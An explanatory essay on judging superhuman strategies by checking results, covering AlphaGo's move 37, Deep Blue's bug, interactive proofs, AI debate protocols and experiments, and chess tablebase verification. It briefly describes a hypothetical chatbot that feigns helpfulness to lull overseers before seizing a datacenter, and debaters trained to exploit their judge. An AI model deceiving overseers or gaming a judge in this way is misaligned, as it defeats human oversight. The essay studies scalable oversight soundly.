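# When checking results can replace understanding a superhuman strategy

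## The problem: judging a move that no expert can explain

Computer programs now produce chess moves, mathematical proofs, software and plans that specialists in those fields cannot follow, and people have to decide whether to rely on them. People can rely on something because somebody understands why it works or because somebody has checked that it works. They already rely on checking alone in much of ordinary life. For example, doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for some seventy years, although, as Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), researchers still do not fully understand how it works.

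A *strategy* is a rule or plan that fixes what to do in each situation. A move is what a strategy produces in one situation, and a bad strategy can produce a good move. *Outcome verification* means accepting or rejecting a strategy by checking what it achieves, without following why it works. It needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what to check, which may differ from what people want. For example, a car with no brakes can pass the test "the engine starts". *Process evidence* is information about how a result came about, such as written reasoning, logs of a program's actions, or a model's internal states.

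Biddulph's *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* distinguishes knowing how to carry out a strategy (*procedural understanding*) from knowing why it works (*causal understanding*). Biddulph takes ibuprofen for pain without knowing the chemistry, so his understanding of it is only procedural. His understanding of tightrope walking is only causal, because he knows that a walker stays up by keeping the centre of gravity steady above the rope, but he would fall off at once. The two kinds tend to converge as the demands grow. Someone who wants to treat many kinds of pain, or to find a substitute when the ibuprofen runs out, will sooner or later do best by learning how the drug works in the body.

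Biddulph's best real example of a machine strategy that people might never understand in either sense is a move in a board game.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless the opponent completely surrounds them and removes them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo won the first game and played black in the second.

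About an hour into that second game, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, in a fairly empty part of the board. At move 37, AlphaGo answered with a black stone diagonally next to it, one line nearer the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and they knew it well as a move against a stone on the third line. It pushes the opponent towards the edge, where he collects territory, and gives the attacker strength facing the middle, which may or may not prove useful later. An opponent on the third line gets little territory this way. On the fourth line he gets more, and the professionals of 2016 had learned that this was too much to give away. After three more stones in the area, AlphaGo played on the other side of the board.

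Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9-dan) commenting in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off, assuming that somebody had entered the move wrongly. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, first found the move odd and then kept calling it beautiful. Another professional, An Younggil, called it "rare and intriguing" and gave equal praise to Lee's answer, which had taken Lee nearly 15 minutes. In these remarks, the three men expressed surprise and, in Fan's case, admiration, but gave no reason why the move was good.

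Google's account of the match said that, by its data, the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. That figure came from AlphaGo itself, and the way the program worked explains both how it produced the figure and why the figure did not show whether the move was good.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two neural networks and a search that uses both. DeepMind trained the *policy network* on about 30 million moves from games between strong amateurs to estimate how likely such a player would be to choose each legal move. The *value network*, trained on games the program played against itself, estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

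The search then simulates a very large number of continuations. At each step, the program takes the move with the highest sum *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average evaluation of all the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore favors moves that people tend to play at first, but their bonus shrinks with every visit, and the choice eventually depends mostly on *Q*. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end of the game. When its thinking time is up, AlphaGo plays the move the search visited most often.

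A move with *P* near 1/10,000 starts with almost no bonus. The day after the game, Redmond, who had talked to the programmers, told the American Go E-Journal that move 37 had been "on the edge of AlphaGo's search" until the analysis of variations made it the first choice. He added that he still did not really understand the mechanics. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers from the formula that *Q* must have been very high to outweigh such a tiny *P*. She also notes that the simulations involve random sampling, so the same program might not have picked the same move if given the same position again.

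This process evidence rules out the slip of the hand that Redmond first suspected, and it shows that the program overrode a human habit after examining what followed. But knowing that "the average evaluation was high" does not help a Go player decide when to play a fifth-line shoulder hit. There may be no better explanation to extract. The variations that follow the move are not complicated and contain no hidden tactic. The hard part was judging whether the resulting shapes would be useful fifty or a hundred moves later, and AlphaGo made that judgement with a network that outputs a number without reasons. Biddulph allows that a trained system may pick up heuristics that simply work, in which case even the system has no causal understanding to pass on.

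Opinions of the move have shifted since. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the move "proved to be decisive", because a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Later Go programs lend this little support. KataGo, a freely available program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, gives nearly the same chance of winning before the move as after it. It does not treat Lee's reply as a mistake, and it finds alternatives for both players that are about as good. It still rates the move as good. In the KataGo analysis that accompanies AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the program would first make one exchange of stones elsewhere and then play the same shoulder hit.

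KataGo can be wrong too, but anyone can download it and repeat the analysis. By contrast, a stone that becomes useful after a hundred moves has not necessarily won the game, because both players spend those moves building around whatever is on the board. KataGo's evaluation also fits Redmond's view at the time that the game stayed balanced into the middle stage and that Lee then played a few slack moves. Move 37 was probably a very good move among several good ones, and it is famous because it looked so strange.

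The move also seems somewhat less strange now. A recent KataGo network, before any search, gives it a probability of about a quarter. The comparison with 1 in 10,000 is loose, because AlphaGo's policy network predicted human players' moves, while KataGo's learned from the program's own games. Still, it suggests that how baffling a move seems depends on how far it is from what a particular generation of experts is used to.

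Professionals quickly learned from some of AlphaGo's moves. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an early corner invasion that textbooks had long criticized for giving the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo played it but left out some of the customary exchanges, and within about a year of the Seoul match at least one professional had tried it in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, adopted another of the program's corner sequences and won with it. Ordinary amateurs have learned less deeply. They have dropped whole families of opening moves because they heard that the programs rate them poorly, and many could not say what is wrong with them.

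### Two odd moves that were faults

Experts shouldn't assume that a strong program is right whenever they can't explain what it does. Move 37 was a good move, but three days later the same program made an inexplicable move that was a mistake.

Lee had lost three games and was playing White in the fourth. He let AlphaGo build up the centre of the board and then, at move 78, wedged a stone into the middle of it. The Chinese professional Gu Li called it a divine move. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. AlphaGo went wrong at move 79, according to the match log in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). It estimated its chance of winning at around 70% at that point, and the estimate did not collapse until about move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of very bad moves up to move 101, which the annotator David Ormerod recognised as typical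 of programs that search the way it does. It resigned at move 180.

Redmond studied the game carefully and became convinced that Lee's wedge, move 78, did not actually work, as Garlock reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016). DeepMind's own team was then still trying to understand what had happened to their program. Three months later, team member Aja Huang said that they had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo now answered move 78 correctly and kept its advantage. Ormerod guessed that the search had pruned the line that mattered. If he was right, the filter that nearly excluded a good move in game 2 did exclude a necessary one in game 4. In any case, the same figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to AlphaGo's sound move in game 2 and Lee's unsound move in game 4, and each player won the game in question.

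The other, murkier case dates from May 1997, when Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, began a six-game rematch against the world champion Garry Kasparov. According to the score of the first game in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, the machine was in a lost position at move 44, when it moved a rook to White's back rank. Kasparov advanced a pawn and Deep Blue resigned. It had other ways to play on. In notes from that year, which ChessBase reprinted with *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, John Nunn looked at a rook check instead, in a line that runs for another ten moves or more.

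Fifteen years later Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had kept Deep Blue from settling on any of the moves it had analysed, so it chose one at random. *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue’s historic win* (2012) quotes Campbell as saying that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". In Silver's stronger account, which Boyd of the University of Houston retells, Kasparov concluded that such a counterintuitive move had to be a sign of superior intelligence, and it shook him. He lost the second game and eventually the match.

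The evidence for the bug is strong, since one of the machine's builders admitted to it, but its effect on Kasparov is conjecture. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats the idea that the bug decided the match as speculation, and Boyd himself says nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. Kasparov was certainly ready to see depth in the machine. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes him on its "very human sense of danger", though he was writing about a different decision, Deep Blue's refusal of a short-term advantage.

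The result of the first game could not have exposed the fault, because Deep Blue was losing anyway and the random move did no visible harm. Only people with access to the program knew about the fault. Kasparov had asked for the detailed logs, but IBM did not release them until after it had retired the machine.

### What an expert's bafflement is worth

A good move looks the same as a random one to experts who have not learned to recognize it. Their confusion is still evidence, and a small calculation with invented figures shows how much.

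Suppose that experts find 5% of good moves baffling and 50% of faulty ones, a rate ten times as high. Suppose also that two engines each play 10,000 moves, and that 99% of the first engine's moves are good, compared with 50% of the second's.

| | Strong engine | Weak engine |
|---|---|---|
| Good moves | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Good moves that baffle experts | 495 | 250 |
| Faulty moves | 100 | 5,000 |
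| Faulty moves that baffle experts | 50 | 2,500 |
| Chance that a baffling move is good | 495 of 545, or 91% | 250 of 2,750, or 9% |

The same experts react the same way in both columns. A move that baffles them is good ten times out of eleven when it comes from the strong engine, but only one time in eleven when it comes from the weak one. The difference comes entirely from how often each engine plays well in general, so an expert's bafflement can't show whether a move is likely to be good unless the engine's track record is also known. Under these assumptions, if about 91% of an engine's moves are good, a baffling move is as likely to be a fault as not.

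An expert's bafflement is still useful evidence when the engine is strong. A move by the 99% engine has a 1% chance of being a fault, but a 9% chance if it baffles the expert, which is ample reason to look again where a fault would be serious. The absence of bafflement is less reassuring than it seems, since half of the strong engine's faults (50 in 100) look normal.

This makes the commentators in Seoul look more sensible than they do in the legend. Before move 37, they had seen AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, who was far below Lee's level, in games where professionals found errors in its play. They had seen it beat Lee only once, so it was reasonable to suspect a mistake. Players still doubted the program's strength after the second game and stopped doubting it only after the third. Trust in programs has gone much further in chess. Carter observes that players now trust engines whose decisions make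 no sense to them, because the engines are unquestionably better, and even grandmasters can't understand perfect play in some endgames.

But a track record is harder to interpret than the table suggests. It usually consists of wins, while the calculation needs the proportion of good moves. A player can make bad moves and still win. Hassabis said that AlphaGo made a bad mistake early in the fifth game, which it won. Counting bad moves requires a judge better than the players, and no such judge existed for AlphaGo in 2016. Five games are also a small sample.

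The record also has to come from situations like the one at hand. Go programs are superhuman at judging quiet positions, but they are weakest in sharp fights where one exact sequence decides the outcome. Suppose the 99% engine plays good moves only 80% of the time in such fights. A baffling move there has a 29% chance of being good, while the overall average would suggest 91%. Lee's wedge in game 4 created such a position, so AlphaGo's three straight wins were a poor guide to how it would respond.

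The 5% of good moves that baffle experts can also shrink as they study the machine's play. If it fell to 1% while experts still found half the faults baffling, a baffling move from the 99% engine would be good only two times in three. Understanding therefore has some value even for people who mean to judge by results, because it makes an expert's bafflement stronger evidence of a fault.

### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

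It may be unclear what we are trusting when we trust a player whose moves we cannot foresee. Yudkowsky discusses this puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using a match between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a weaker player than either, so in any position he can only guess that they will play the best move he can find himself. His guess is therefore the same for both men. So what does he believe when he believes that Kasparov is the stronger player?

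His answer is that the belief is about the result. He expects the game to end in one of the enormous number of final positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against his prediction. The prediction can fail even though it covers none of the moves. A player strong enough to justify it will often be unpredictable, since anyone who could always predict Kasparov's next move could play as well as Kasparov.

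This works only if the player is in fact stronger and the observer knows the player's goal. Strength has to be judged from track record, which has the problems described above. As for the goal, Yudkowsky says explicitly that he can foresee the end of the game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. In chess this hardly feels like an assumption, since the rules define winning and a professional in a match wants to win.

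DeepMind built AlphaGo to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Professionals tend to read a loss of points as a loss of ground, so they kept seeing errors when the program gave up territory it did not need. Late in game 2, commentators declared AlphaGo's move 167 a blatant mistake that gave Lee a chance. An Younggil later wondered whether such slack-looking moves were better read as "a declaration of victory". Judging AlphaGo by its winning margin would have underrated a program that was doing exactly what its builders had asked of it.

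In that case, the gap between the assumed goal and the real one was small, and the builders could explain it. Biddulph describes a worse case, a hypothetical chatbot whose strategy looks like "answer questions in a friendly and helpful way". Every conversation anyone checks fits that description. The causal explanation is that friendly answers lull its overseers into complacency, so that it can one day seize control of the datacenter. An observer who assumed that the goal was helpfulness would correctly predict helpful answers until the day the overseers gave the chatbot the permissions it needed. Biddulph notes that the full procedure would have included the takeover all along, but checking ordinary conversations would never have revealed it.

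## Working out whether the result can be checked at all

The claim that Biddulph's chatbot is helpful covers all its conversations, including future ones. Anyone who wants to judge a strategy by its results should therefore first write out the claim in full. How much checking the claim needs depends largely on whether it has the form "there is" or "for every", and people easily confuse the two.

A claim to have found a solution needs one check. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number made by multiplying two secret primes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number, its two 135-digit factors and almost nothing else. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one graphics processor running for 30 years). Confirming the result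 takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. Readers can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

This check works no matter how anyone found the factors. Earlier that month Eric Lu, an engineer at the start-up Cognition, had posted a 130-digit factor of another challenge number, RSA-260, and said he had used pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he had tried primes at random, which can't be right because there are more than 10^127 primes of that length. One division is still enough to confirm the factor.

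Checking the claim that a strategy wins against every reply takes much more work. Suppose a program produces a chess strategy that is meant to force a win. The strategy fixes the program's moves, so a checker can ignore the alternatives, but it has to follow every move the opponent might make, because one losing line refutes the claim. With 30 replies per turn, a strategy three turns deep has 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines to check. One ten turns deep has 30^10, or about 5.9 × 10^14, which would take a computer almost 19 years at a million lines a second.

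Having the strategy reduces the number of lines to check. Someone who had to find it would also have to consider 30 options for each of their own moves, which makes 30^6, or 729 million, lines over three turns. But the checker's count still grows thirtyfold with every turn. Tablebases, the databases of solved chess endgames, avoid this growth by storing positions rather than lines, because many lines lead to the same position.

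Checking that a move is the best one can be as hard as finding it. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so anyone with a quick way to check whether a move is best could find the best move quickly by checking each one. If finding the best move is slow, checking it must be slow too. This argument works only because the list of candidates is short. Nobody can run through all the possible 135-digit factors of RSA-896, which is why checking a factor can be so much easier than finding one. At move 37, AlphaGo had only about 325 empty points to choose from, and nobody could check that its choice was the best one.

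### Certificates, and why chess lacks short ones

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with *n*, the size of the input (the number of digits, for example). They roughly define a "quick" program as one that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can always answer in polynomial time.

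The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers are quick to confirm given a *certificate*, which is extra information of polynomial length. A polynomial-time verifier must accept at least one certificate when the answer is yes and reject every certificate when the answer is no. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and *k*?" is in NP because the factor can serve as the certificate.

The opposite claim, that a number has *no* factor in some range, also has a short certificate, even though it covers every number in the range. One such claim is that RSA-896 has no divisor from 2 up to just below its smaller known factor. This covers more than 10^134 numbers, but a verifier only has to multiply the two known factors and run a quick test that both are prime. A number has only one prime factorisation, so no smaller divisor can exist. A "for every" claim can therefore be checked without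 going through every case if somebody finds a certificate that covers all the cases at once, such as a formal proof.

Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lies outside P. Most specialists expect that many do, but Eisele notes that the question was still open in December 2026. There could be a quick method for factoring that everyone has missed.

The ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so specialists study a generalised game on *n* × *n* boards with more pieces. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position of this game is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve within 2^(*n*^*k*) steps, for some fixed *k*. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class translates quickly into a chess position. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution, so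 generalised chess has none either.

A winning strategy can be too long to serve as a certificate here, because a forced win can take exponentially many moves and the strategy may need a reply for exponentially many positions. Short certificates might still exist, but then NP would equal EXPTIME, which hardly anyone expects. If the rules end every game after a polynomial number of moves, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

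### Questioning a stronger machine

A verifier that can ask questions can check more than one that only reads a certificate. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier picks its questions at random so the prover can't prepare for them. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. The theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers the claim "this wins against every reply" in any game with a polynomial limit on its length.

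Shamir built on a method for checking counts. For example, suppose a lamp has three switches and lights if the third is on or if the first two are both on. The prover claims that 5 of the 8 settings light it. The verifier first turns the rule into the formula *f* = *xy* + *z* − *xyz*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are the three switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The formula equals 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. The prover and verifier then proceed as follows.

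1. The prover adds up *f* over all settings of the second and third switches, leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 2 + *x*. The verifier tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 2 + 3 = 5, as claimed. It then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in for *x*. The prover must now defend the total 9.
2. The prover adds up *f* over the third switch only, with *x* = 7, and sends 1 + 7*y*. The verifier gets 1 + 8 = 9, picks *y* = 4 at random, and has a new total of 29.
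3. The prover sends 28 − 27*z*. The verifier gets 28 + 1 = 29 and picks *z* = 3, which gives −53. It now works out *f* itself for 7, 4 and 3, also gets −53, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 6. The true expression 2 + *x* gives a total of 5, so the prover would need a false one, such as 2 + 2*x*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier's random number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of landing where they cross. Otherwise the prover has another false total to defend (16 instead of 9, if the number is 7), which the verifier catches in the last step by calculating the true value. Over three rounds, a false claim has at most about a 3% chance of going undetected, and a wider range of random numbers makes that chance as small as needed. With 100 switches, the verifier can check the count in 100 rounds without learning why it is right, while counting directly would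 mean trying about 10^30 settings.

The method depends on setting a switch to 7, which makes sense for a formula but not for a human opinion. A person can judge a contract with or without a clause, but not one in which the clause has the value 7. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false once the computation can consult a black box, which is how they model human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover proofs to such computations, but most of the work on human judges has added a second machine.

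### Two machines arguing before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue over a question in short statements, each trying to win, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The paper compares this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a move is good but can count the score after two strong players have played the game out from there.

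Each round of debate lets a judge check claims with one more "there is" or "for every". A judge who assesses a single answer can settle questions in NP. If an opponent replies to that answer, the judge can settle claims of the form "there is an answer that survives every objection". Irving and colleagues proved that with a polynomial number of rounds, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

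One example is counting primes. Alice says how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about 30 halvings. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the judge has to apply the test without error. The theorem assumes that Bob knows, because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

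In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the honest debater doesn't need unlimited computing power. It needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with no computing limits, and the judge consults human opinion a fixed number of times however long the argument is. However, the debaters must be able to write out a complete chain of reasoning that people could check if they had enough time, and AlphaGo had no such chain for move 37.

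In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge compares that step with its two inputs. If the computation is a circuit of about a billion simple gates, the judge reads 33 bits, 30 to identify the step and 3 for its result and two inputs. The debaters are again all-powerful, so Bob always finds the error if there is one.

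A real Bob may know that there is an error and be unable to find it. Until September 2026, RSA-896 was known not to be prime, but its factors were unknown, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing a factor. If Alice had claimed before then that RSA-896 was prime, she could have divided the possible factors into ranges and denied that any range contained one. Bob would have known that at least one denial was false, but not which. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and it has occurred in experiments with human debaters as well as in theory.

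*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. He gives a probability for each of Alice's subclaims, and she earns points only by showing that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If the lie is hidden in one of *q* ranges and neither of them knows which, Bob gives each range a 1/*q* chance of being the false one, and Alice can't show that any of these probabilities is too high or too low.

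For an honest Alice to win, the theorem requires that she can answer every subclaim herself and that her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies favour a drug, the majority stands until someone overturns a quarter of the favourable ones. An honest Bob can resist a false argument even without stability, so the protocol's drawback is that it rejects some true arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error.

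### How debate has done in experiments

In the theorems, the judge has to get only one small step right, but people and AI models often get such steps wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

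Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of this mixed record. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming and logic puzzles, a second copy criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge mostly summarised the objections as testimony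 instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. One critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so the long exchanges that matter so much in the theorems have not yet proved useful in this setting.

They also summarise a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four games declined as the gap between the models grew. That is worrying if debate is meant to oversee strongly superhuman systems.

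Debate may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns training in which an AI judge gives the rewards. Carro and colleagues call it the first evidence that debate makes models less likely to score well by unwanted means. They also cite work from the same year in which debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate but learned to exploit the judge.

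### Is checking generally easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, argued in 2022 that checking is much easier than producing in almost every area of research and engineering. His examples came from fields he had worked in and some he knew less well. People recognise a good computer science paper more easily than they write one. They can tell that quantum mechanics explains the known observations, though few could have invented it. Testing a graphics chip is far easier than designing one, and judging a program is easier than writing it if the programmer also supplies explanations and good tests.

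These examples are convincing for the claims in the middle column below. Those on the right are harder.

| Product | Claim that is fairly easy to check | Claim that covers every case |
|---|---|---|
| Program | It passes these tests | No input makes it fail |
| Graphics chip | It runs these programs correctly and fast | No input triggers a hidden fault |
| Physical theory | It fits the measurements so far | It will fit every future measurement |
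| Research paper | Experts find the main idea important | Every step of the proofs is correct |

The middle column is usually enough for engineers, because few makers of graphics chips are trying to hide faults. Christiano accepted that someone could build a chip that only seems useful, but thought this would be much harder than building a useful one.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied with an example from the theory of computing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can check, for every program, whether it stops. Wentworth expects trouble wherever a check has to work for any input, especially if an adversary chooses the input.

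Christiano answered that a customer can send the work back. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one so close to six inches that it is hard to measure, can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop. This answers Wentworth's example well, but it means rejecting all work that comes without a certificate, including good work such as AlphaGo's move 37.

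Wentworth's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that much expertise consists of knowing what to ask, so a customer without it will check the wrong thing. They may correctly confirm that a program works but never think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. A faster verifier would not help them, because they would still be checking the wrong claim.

The two men also disagreed about hidden flaws. Christiano argued that security holes in software are hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points them out, so one AI can look for holes in another's code. An input that breaks the program proves that a hole exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none, however good the searcher. An example from mathematics gives some support to both men. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted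 it for eleven years, but they could see the mistake once Percy Heawood had pointed it out.

Wentworth doubted that people always recognise a flaw when shown it, and cited the unreliability of juries. This is weak evidence, since juries can go wrong for many other reasons. Carro and colleagues provide better evidence: after a debate in which one side defended the truth, 42% of the human judges still chose the false statement. However, the debates were short, and the judges were non-experts who could not run a test or look anything up. In software, a judge can often run the program on the input that exposes the flaw and watch it fail.

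Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed in 2025 that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He reasons that developers can train a model on any task where they can score many attempts quickly, cheaply and objectively. Under this rule, a task must be possible to solve as well as easy to verify. A factorisation of RSA-2048, a challenge number of the size people use in practice, would be about as easy to check as that of RSA-896, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that it is still out of reach for ordinary computers. The rule also applies only to the claim that the score tests. If developers score a program by 50 tests, they should expect AI to become good at writing programs that pass those tests, but the programs may still fail on other inputs.

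Yudkowsky took the most pessimistic position in this dispute when he wrote in "AGI Ruin" (2022) that no output of a superhuman AI is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by humans before they use it. Because this claim covers every possible output, one counterexample would refute it, but nobody can confirm it by examining plans one at a time. His main reason for believing it is that such an AI would consider options and foresee consequences that people can't. Christiano called the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because people often check work they could not have done themselves.

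Yudkowsky's case is strong for a plan of action in the world. The claim that the plan will go well has to hold however people, markets and nature respond, and humanity might be able to try it only once. Checking such a plan is harder than checking a chess move, because the rules of chess supply a complete list of the opponent's possible replies, and a plan comes with no such list. Yudkowsky's case is much weaker for outputs that come with certificates, such as a proof or a factorisation, and he has not ruled out that something of that kind could be powerful enough.

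## Checking every case: solved chess endgames

When only a few chess pieces are left, a computer can go through every position they can form. The resulting *tablebase* gives the result of each position under perfect play by both sides, usually with the number of moves a win takes. A player with the table needs no other skill, because they can look up the position each move leads to and choose the best move. Public tables cover endings with up to seven pieces, including kings.

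### Working backwards from checkmate

Programs build these tables by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from finished games and works backwards. A small example is king and queen against a lone king. Players name a square by its column (a to h, from White's left) and its row (1 to 8, from White's side), so a8 is the far left corner. White's king stays on c6 throughout.

1. The program writes 0 next to every position in which Black is already in checkmate. In one of them, the black king is on a8 and the white queen on b7. The queen attacks the king and all its escape squares, and the king can't take the queen because White's king protects it.
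2. It writes 1 next to every position in which White can move to a 0. If the black king is on a8 and the queen on e7, the queen can mate on b7. If the black king is on c8 instead, the queen can mate on c7.
3. It then looks for positions in which *every* Black move leads to a 1. With the black king on b8 and the queen on e7, the king can go only to a8 or c8. White mates at once in both cases, so this position gets a 1 too. If the queen were on e1, the king could also go to a7, where White has no immediate mate, so the program leaves that position blank for now.
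4. With the black king on b8, the queen on e1 and White to move, the queen can go to e7 and reach the position in step 3. This takes one move more, so the program writes 2. It carries on with higher numbers until a full pass adds nothing. White can't force a win from the positions that are still blank.

In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd defines these steps exactly, and step 3 needs an extra condition. Suppose the black king is on a8 and White plays the queen to c7 instead of b7. Black is not in check but has no legal move, so the game is a draw by stalemate. "Every Black move loses" is still true, but only because there are no moves. Hurd's definition therefore also requires Black to have at least one legal move.

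By his count, White wins all 144,508 positions of this ending with White to move in at most ten moves. With Black to move, White wins 90% of the positions. In the rest, Black can take the queen or is in stalemate.

### Looking one move ahead is enough

A finished table is much easier to check than the length of its wins suggests. *Formally Verified Endgame Tables* (Hurd, 2011) gives the rule every entry must obey. Checkmate has value 0. If White is to move, the position's value is one more than the smallest value White can reach. If Black is to move, it is the largest value Black can reach. A blank entry counts as infinity.

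A table that follows this rule everywhere must be right. If a position with White to move has the value 262, White can move to a position with the value 261, and no reply by Black leads to a higher number. White can then get to 260, and so on down to mate. If a position is blank, every White move leads to another blank, where Black either has a reply that leads to a further blank or is in stalemate, so White cannot force mate.

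This argument depends on the numbers. If the table recorded only "won" or "drawn", two positions could each be labelled "won" because White can get from either to the other, and White could go back and forth between them forever.

The work of checking grows with the number of positions, not the number of lines of play, which would be far too many to follow in a 262-move win. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) went through about 6.2 billion arrangements for most six-piece endings without pawns. In the ending of rook and knight against two knights, White has at most 30 moves in any position and Black at most 24, so a complete check takes at most about 330 billion look-ups. At a million look-ups a second, that takes less than four days.

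The same method can test a strategy that someone else supplied. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes how to check a table that gives White's move in each position. The checker works backwards through the positions and confirms that those moves win for White from every one.

Checking is still a large part of the job in practice. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004), in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, computed 13 trillion positions of checkers, and verification took about 40% of the time. They also compared every position with the earlier tables, because a quick scan of each new part for contradictions would have missed some errors. This meant repeating most of the work.

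### Wins that nobody can follow

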